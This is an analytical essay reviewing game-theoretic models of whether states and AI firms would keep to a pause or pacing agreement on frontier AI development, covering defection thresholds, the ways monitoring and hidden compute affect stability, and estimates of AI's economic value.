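A simple test of whether a state would defect appears in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes tamper-resistant devices that would let AI chips prove what they are doing. Life under the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth *u*, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *x*. If it does not, the state that defected first wins with probability *m*. The agreement is stable if

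*u*(1 − *x*)*m* < 1.

With *u* at 1.5 and *x* at 10%, defecting would benefit a state only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning. If its rival detected the breach quickly and responded, the state's chance of winning would be closer to 50%.

The table shows the chance of winning at which defection starts to pay.

| Value of winning, relative to the agreement | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
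|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Never pays |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

An agreement not to race becomes weaker as winning becomes more valuable, unless the agreement becomes more valuable too. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would defect once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement, even if its rival responded instantly and each then had an even chance of winning. As in a cartel, growth that raises the value of winning and the value of the agreement in the same proportion does not affect whether a state defects.

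The reassuring result depends on setting *u* to 1.5. According to the paper, *u* would be near 1 if states cared little for gains beyond what they already had, and between 2 and 10 if they valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained. At *u* = 2, a state needs only a 56% chance of winning to justify defecting at the same 10% risk.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it may be, because a state has less to lose by racing if it expects life under a victorious rival to be tolerable. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning and faces a 10% risk of catastrophe, with *u*, the value of winning, at 1.5. If defeat is worth 0, defecting is worth 0.945, less than the 1 it gets from complying, so it complies. If defeat is worth 0.3, defecting is worth 1.026, so it cheats.

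### Four strategic worlds

In the defection test, a catastrophe can be no worse for a state than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit and asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. They may differ in capability, and σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing when *W* is 1 and as much as the winner when *W* is 0. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which may be greater than 1.

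In the model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%.

When its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause too if

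*C* ≥ *Wz*(1 − e^(−*k*/σ)) / *k* − 1,

where *k* is the risk from racing and *z* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing against a paused rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. That is worth a 15% risk of catastrophe unless *C* is at least about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state would pause only if *C* were at least about 8.9.

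These thresholds define the four worlds in the model:

- **Preemption:** racing is the only stable outcome. For equally matched states, this holds when *C* is below 1.6.
- **Trust:** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Equally matched states are in this world when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses whatever the other does, which requires *C* to be above 8.9 if they are equally matched.
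- **Subversion:** the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens when *C* is between about 1.0 and 3.7. The leader has little to gain from haste, but the laggard's best hope is to cut corners.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, equally matched states need a *C* of only about 0.8 to sustain a pause.

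The prisoner's dilemma is one case of Preemption, so people who disagree about which game describes AI are disagreeing about the size of *C* and the other variables. Two studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also combine competition with possible cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two views in one model that includes earnings along the way and beliefs about costs and timelines, according to Roussel and colleagues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

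### Whether perceived danger is outgrowing perceived value

In Roussel and colleagues' model, *C* is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win. If the expected value of winning doubles while the feared loss stays the same, *C* halves. Two equal states could sustain a mutual pause at a *C* of 2.4 but not at 1.2. Whether restraint lasts therefore depends on whether governments' fear of catastrophe grows faster than the value they place on winning.

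The effect of AI's growing value on restraint also depends on who would benefit. For equal states with σ at 0.1, a mutual pause requires the gap in value between a safe win and a catastrophe to be at least 2.6 times the gap between winning and losing. If AI's benefits will reach winner and loser alike, growth in those benefits widens only the first gap, and restraint becomes easier. If only the winner will benefit, growth widens both gaps by the same amount, and restraint becomes harder.

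This model leaves out any losses from waiting. If both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. The choice therefore resembles one between careful and reckless development more than one between development and a long ban. Roussel and colleagues recognise that their model, in which each state chooses only once, omits time. They expect that over a longer contest a state would pause only until further gains in safety were worth less to it than getting ahead.

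To show that perceived danger is rising, they cite two documents from 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and leading researchers and company heads issued a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 polls, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Governments then held a safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and several governments created AI safety institutes.

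This evidence shows that concern became widespread in 2023 and 2024, but not that it has continued to grow, because single polls with different questions cannot establish a trend. Roussel and colleagues also cite the American executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More importantly, *C* is a ratio, and they offer no comparable measure of how much governments' estimates of the prize have risen. In *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), an essay about the paper, they accept that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest that the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing. By their own account, then, a moratorium would probably not yet serve those powers' interests.

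### Pacing development to match safety

The models described so far treat racing as a single decision, but developers can change their speed at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that change their speed over time, with several AI leaders' 2026 calls for pacing in mind. They suggest the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

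Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest possible. Its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control more capable systems. Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a yearly rate, called the hazard, that may increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

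Until then, firm *i*, facing rival *j*, earns

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Each firm's profit grows at α − β a year if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both keep pace with safety.

Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount the future. If they start level with each other and with the safety threshold, pacing together forever is worth

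1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

times each firm's current yearly profit. Racing together is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ),

where λ is the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make a race worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the denominator for pacing is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ,

which simplifies to

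λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up each year by pacing. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms are better off pacing when the effective hazard is at least 5% a year.

That comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together. Whether each would choose it separately is another matter. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and safety. They find three regions:

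- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The table applies these results with illustrative values: α is 30% a year, β is 20%, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 12%. The hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and payoffs are multiples of current yearly profit.

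| Hazard | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 20.0 | Racing only |
| 5% | 14.3 | 14.3 | Both |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Both |
| 16% | 14.3 | 5.6 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 3%, a firm can always secure at least the value of a joint race by racing alone, because its rival can never get ahead of it. If that value exceeds the value of pacing, no promise to pace can hold. At 8%, both firms would be much better off pacing, but a race can still persist because a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless gives up its own growth, at rate α, without the benefit of a slower rival. The hazard must exceed 15% before a leader would slow down against such a rival.

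The lower cutoff is the same as the point at which joint pacing becomes better than joint racing, because each firm sees the other's speed at once. A firm that accelerates cannot build a lead before its rival responds, so it gains almost nothing by trying to break out, and the main question is whether the firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh also show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the threat to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing exactly when joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing.

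Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, pacing requires them to stop until safety catches up, earning no extra profit while existing systems continue to pose a risk. With the values in the table and a hazard of 8%, waiting is better than racing only if it takes less than about three years. Firms that would have to wait longer will race, even though they would have gained by pacing from the beginning. This suggests that restraint becomes harder if it starts late.

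### Hidden capability

AI companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between developing a system and deploying it. The rival sees a system only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to generate profit and risk. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for the whole delay before anyone notices, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival then races too.

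In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table, the longest delay that allows pacing is zero at a hazard of 5%, about 17 months at 6% and a little over four years at 8%. A large shared danger can therefore make up for a good deal of secrecy, but one that only just makes pacing worthwhile cannot. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, and below the lower cutoff it fails whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting outside evaluators.

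### Why growth matters and size does not

As in the simplest cartel, multiplying every profit by a thousand changes none of the cutoffs, because the gain from racing and the loss from a disaster both grow a thousandfold. The decision depends on how the percentage by which further progress would raise profits compares with the yearly chance of losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same rule in *Racing to Ruin*: a firm whose rival has stopped should also stop once the percentage growth in its profit no longer exceeds the risk of ruin. For example, a firm that expects 4% growth from another year's progress should not accept a 5% risk of ruin to get it.

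If this is right, AI's rising value does not make restraint harder as long as that value grows at a steady rate. With growth of 10% a year, the case for pacing is as strong in year twenty as in year one. The case would weaken if growth accelerated. If profits in a race grew at 20% a year instead of 10%, the hazard needed to justify pacing would double from 5% to 10%. Slower growth would make restraint easier, even if AI were by then the largest industry in the world.

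The rule assumes that a firm has only its AI profits to lose. A government also has a population and an existing economy to protect. Suppose that these are worth a fixed amount each year, that a catastrophe would end them, and that the hazard is 3%. With the other values in the table, a government would prefer pacing only while these other benefits were worth at least 3.4 times its current yearly gains from AI. As those gains grew relative to the other benefits, the government would start to prefer a race, as pessimists expect, even if the growth rate and the hazard stayed the same.

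The model also assumes that both firms know the true hazard. If it is 8% but one firm believes it is 3%, that firm will race even if its rival knows the true figure.

### When safety makes cheating more attractive

A successful pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which is one of the reasons states have to keep to it. In the defection test above, suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that a defector would have an 80% chance of winning. A 30% risk of catastrophe would deter defection, which would be worth only 0.84 times as much as the agreement. If safety research during the pause cut the risk to 10%, defecting would be worth 1.08 times as much and the agreement would fail, even though AI had become no more valuable. Likewise, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, cutting the risk of racing from 15% to 5% raises the *C* that equal states need for a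 mutual pause from about 1.6 to 2.9.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect among three competing laboratories. Each bears only part of the danger from its speed but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier. In an illustrative scenario, a race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to their original speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they devote more computing power to capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

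Safety progress has the opposite effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, making pacing easier to justify. With the values used in the table, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed to justify pacing from 5% to 2%. Better safety lets both firms advance faster under pacing, so they gain more by complying. During a pause, capability stays fixed however much researchers learn. If firms that start level with the threshold pause for two years while safety advances at half the maximum speed, either could then race for another two years before facing any danger, and only the other firm's response would deter it during that time.

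Defecting from a pause is harmless once the pause has made further development safe, but it is dangerous while researchers have reduced the risk without removing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a defector with a large lead could also slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety. This would further lower the defector's own estimate of the risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe would still threaten everyone, but it might no longer deter a state that expected to win the race.

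## A model of a monitored pause whose stability changes month by month

Fudenberg and Koh measure how much secrecy a pacing agreement can withstand. With a constant hazard, that amount does not depend on how long the agreement has lasted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, Gan finds that the time available to respond to a secret advance during a pause shrinks every month, even if nobody cheats. Gan's model gives a date after which the agreement can no longer hold, and its formulas show how that date moves when AI becomes more valuable.

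The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They propose to stop capability research for three years while safety research continues. Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, a proposed five-year pause between the United States and China.

### What each country stands to gain

At a review date during the pause, the governments can agree to continue it under monitoring. Each government then either complies or secretly advances, and the game ends after that one round of choices.

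Each country puts a value *Y* on surviving and a further value *Z* on strategic control. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. In Gan's baseline, *Y* is 1 and *Z* is 4.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | Payoff |
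|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (*Y* + *Z*/2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (*Y* + *Z*) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (*Y* + *Z*/2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × *Y* − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Pausing has a waiting cost of 0.2, and the breakout prize is 3.2 − 2.5, or 0.7. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0. Cooperation would give each country 1.5 more, with 0.9 coming from lower catastrophe risk and 0.6 from money saved on development.

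### The two limits on monitoring

Both countries pay for monitoring in advance. Its intensity, *m*, is the average number of times per month that it would expose a country that is cheating. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of exposing the cheating in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

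The other country's threat to restart is credible because restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Compared with waiting, restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but development spending and added danger reduce that gain by 0.8, to 0.4.

Compliance is the better choice when monitoring is intense enough that

*m* ≥ ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] / *w*.

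With the baseline payoffs, this is ln(2.2/1.5) / *w*, or 0.383 / *w*. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating. Each unit of *m* costs 27, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that both countries will pay for. This requires a response window of at least

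27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.89 months,

which Gan calls the critical window.

Monitoring can deter cheating without being likely to catch it. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time is enough to deter one. A government that broke out anyway would succeed about two times in three. If the other country insisted on holding that chance of success to 10%, it would need more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Cautious governments might therefore reject an agreement that is stable in the model. Even with enough monitoring, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so the model shows when cooperation is possible, not whether it will happen.

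### Why the response window shrinks

The follower can catch up with a halted leader through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. In the model, diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Its contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives both the lead and the catch-up time as judgements. Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit them, and the 81% share is a result of the model, not a measurement.

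Both countries' capabilities stay fixed during the pause, but Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, so a programme's research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has the same distance to cover but covers it faster. It would take 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months after two. The visible gap between the countries never changes, whereas Powell's rising states grow visibly stronger.

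| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, if the countries monitored each other enough to deter a breakout, each would get less than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement possible until month 31.8. By then, the pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the first day.

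Slow responses also make support end sooner. If the leader needs a month to restart after exposing a cheat, support lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would be quick enough if it started at the beginning of the pause, but if it started a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

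All of this depends on Gan's assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the model, if the follower cheated from the first day while the leader waited out the full three years, the follower would overtake the leader. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6, because a follower that has moved ahead has nobody left to learn from and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. So the follower's breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for an attack or for coercion.

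### What happens as AI becomes more valuable

Gan's dates hold the payoffs fixed, so they leave out the effect that pessimists about restraint care about most. The general formula for the critical window can fill this gap:

27 × ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] / (cooperation − race).

The table applies it to payoffs that Gan does not consider. Apart from the baseline, its figures are new calculations rather than Gan's results. The dates are estimates based on Gan's catch-up times.

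| What has changed | Cooperation | Breakout | Race | Critical window (months) | Agreement possible until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 | Month 19 |
| Value of control rises from 4 to 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 8.9 | Month 11 |
| Value of control rises from 4 to 16 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 | Month 17 |
| Only the breakout payoff rises, by 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 8.5 | Month 13 |
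| Cost of pausing rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10.9 | Month 4 |
| Cost of pausing rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 13.6 | Never possible |

Doubling the value of control triples the breakout prize, from 0.7 to 2.1, and shortens the agreement by about eight months. Doubling the value again raises the prize to 4.9, yet the agreement lasts longer than after the first doubling. A more valuable future makes breaking out more tempting, but it also gives both countries more to lose in a dangerous race, so they will pay for more monitoring. Their willingness to pay grows faster than the temptation once the value exceeds about 8, and the agreement becomes more durable than in the baseline once it exceeds about 19.

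This recovery depends on both governments believing that cooperation reduces the risk of catastrophe. If they thought the risk was 10% whatever they did, cooperation would save them only the 0.6 in development costs, however valuable control became. With the baseline value of control, the critical window would then be about 49 months, and they would never agree.

A rising loss from pausing has no such benefit. It lowers the value of cooperation while leaving the payoffs from a breakout and a race unchanged, which makes cheating more tempting and monitoring less worthwhile. Adding 0.2 to the loss from pausing does more damage than adding 0.2 to the breakout payoff. It also does more damage than doubling the value of control, which adds 3.2 to the breakout payoff. No agreement is possible once the loss from pausing passes about 0.44, an increase of about 0.24, or roughly a tenth of the original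 value of cooperation.

Part of this result comes from Gan's assumption that a cheat escapes the waiting cost entirely. If secrecy made a cheat bear any increase in that cost too, raising the cost of pausing to 0.4 would lift the critical window to 8.9 months instead of 10.9. That would do about as much damage as doubling the value of control.

The payoffs can also grow during the pause, if the countries play the game again at each review date with that date's payoffs. If the cost of pausing starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 a year, the agreement fails at about month 12 instead of month 19. If the value of control doubles every year, it fails at about month 11. If the value of control doubles every six months, it passes quickly through the range where it does the most harm, and the agreement remains possible until the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed. A slow rise in the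 cost of pausing can therefore defeat the agreement, while even fast growth in the value of control does not always do so.

Like the game, these calculations have the weakness of treating each review in isolation. If governments could foresee the month of failure, the agreement could unravel backward from that month, as in the repeated game. But Gan points out that the prospect of repeated renewal could also make cooperation easier. Gan also says that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*. The directions of these effects are therefore more informative than the dates.

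### Rivals that are more alike

The follower in Gan's model depends heavily on the leader's ideas, and its own research moves only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. A stronger follower would leave the leader less time to respond. The table compares followers that make progress in different ways, all with the same six-month lag.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement possible until |
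|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Keeps pace through its own research alone | 6.0 | Never possible |
| Has as much computing power as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never possible |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. If monitoring cost half as much, the window needed would be about 3.4 months and an agreement could start. It would last only about five months, however, according to Gan's formula for this case.

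Between countries with equal capabilities, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead the cheat needs. Suppose that a breakout becomes decisive once it covers as much ground as a full-speed programme would cover in its first 12 months. In month *t* of the pause, the time a secret programme needs to cover that ground is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*t*/12)) months,

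which is 12 at the start, about 7 after one year and 3.9 after two. An agreement is possible until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is decisive, it is never possible, and if a breakout has to cover 18 months' worth, it is possible until month 22.8.

Rivals may also have different prospects in an open race. If the leader would win 55% of control instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating, and support ends in month 10.8, or in month 2.9 if the leader would win 60%. If the follower expects 55%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. In this model, equal computing power weakens the agreement, while better race prospects for the follower strengthen it.

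The baseline also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. But the leader's computing power would grow during the pause too, which would shorten that time. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond runs out first, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

### Making the pause safer

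The follower in the baseline does less productive safety research than the leader. Gan considers an agreement that requires the two countries to match each other's safety research and lets inspectors check it. In simulations of a three-year pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same proportional cut in the game reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement is possible until month 25.5. The gain disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

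The requirement helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a race safer, since Gan assumes that it ends when anyone cheats. Safety research might make a race safer too. If it cut the risk in a race from 40% to 30% and changed nothing else, the critical window would be 10.3 months by the same formula, and support would end before month 6. Safety findings that a country could keep after leaving would therefore do less to sustain the agreement than protections that depend on continued cooperation, such as joint incident response.

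Too much danger can also undermine the agreement, by making a country unwilling to restart development even after it catches another cheating. Gan's own simulations assume higher risks than the game does, with an 80% risk of catastrophe in a race. At that level, the control a country could recover by restarting is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. In simulations with much lower risks, 28% for a race, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation gains so little that support ends almost immediately.

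### What monitoring might really cost

At the start of the pause, each country in Gan's model spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than the 0.8 it would cost to develop AI. Estimates of the real cost of inspecting known data centres are far lower. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the agreement would be possible until shortly before the scheduled restart.

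But a finding in Gan's game means exposing a secret programme, which is harder than watching a declared one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a hidden data centre must be for inspectors to be likely to miss it. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides a data centre, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

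Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. These would probably be scattered among many owners, but even a modest hidden stock could matter, because Gan's follower catches up in a year with research equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring while the open projects advance, but not during a full pause, when they stand still.

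Better control of new chips could slow the decline in the response window. Gan assumes that a secret programme's computing power grows along with everyone else's. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory, because one company makes almost all advanced processors, three make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If no new chips escaped tracking, a secret programme would have to rely on those hidden before the agreement began.

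It could still benefit from better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two large language models. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, and testing them there takes enough computing to attract attention. Scher also guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

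The cost of finding a cheat is therefore unlikely to stay fixed, although it is fixed in Gan's game. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to search for smaller sites, which more countries and companies could run. With the baseline payoffs, a 25% rise in the cost of monitoring over the first year would end the agreement at month 12. If a site is small enough, inspectors may not find it even if they spend more.

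### What inspectors might learn

Governments may refuse inspections for reasons other than expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit that shows a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. An agreement needs inspections open enough to expose cheating, but not so open that the inspecting side can use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

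Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of inspectors out of their model because it is typically negligible beside the costs of arming and war. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would respond to an arms build-up as quickly as it would without an agreement, so the cheat would gain nothing from having signed. Gan's formula is consistent with this, since the critical window shrinks to nothing as monitoring becomes free. On this view, a growing breakout prize threatens an agreement only by raising the amount of inspection needed, perhaps beyond what a state can safely allow.

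Their cases fit this account. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how weak its defences were.

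In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

For AI, inspectors may need to examine the sensitive material itself. Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers, search warrants and software that monitors employees' computers. Many of them would show outsiders a company's methods or a state's military projects. One proposal, similar to the missile sensor, is to have an AI system review a developer's code and report only whether the code broke the rules. Inspectors would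 still have to check that the system received all the code and that nobody had tampered with it.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this loss of security. The omission matters most when AI's military value is growing, because the secrets inspectors might see also become more valuable. In the calculations above, the agreement recovers when the value of control reaches 16 only because the monitoring cost stays the same. If the added risk to each country's secrets raised that cost by about 60%, no agreement would be possible at a value of 16, even on the first day.

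## How large the forgone value is, and whether it is rising

Gan says that no evidence guides the values in the model of a monitored pause, but economists can still estimate part of the value forgone in a pause. "The value of AI" can mean developers' revenue, national output, lives and health, or military power. These benefits go to different people and need not rise together.

### What developers earn and spend

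Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Revenue is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to what society would lose through restraint. It leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, including the whole benefit of free services, and counts sales that AI firms merely take from other companies.

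Investment shows what firms expect to earn later. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the whole AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

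The big cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). If that increase comes in 2027 and the group of firms is much the same, their spending will have doubled in 2026 and risen by about two-thirds in 2027. Spending would then be growing faster in dollars but more slowly in percentage terms, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models the percentage increase is what tempts a firm to race.

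These expectations may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Alphabet announced sharply higher revenue but negative free cash flow, and the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value in a day.

### What AI adds to national output

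In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the figure was about 0.6%. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman entered this extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main economic model, assuming that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output.

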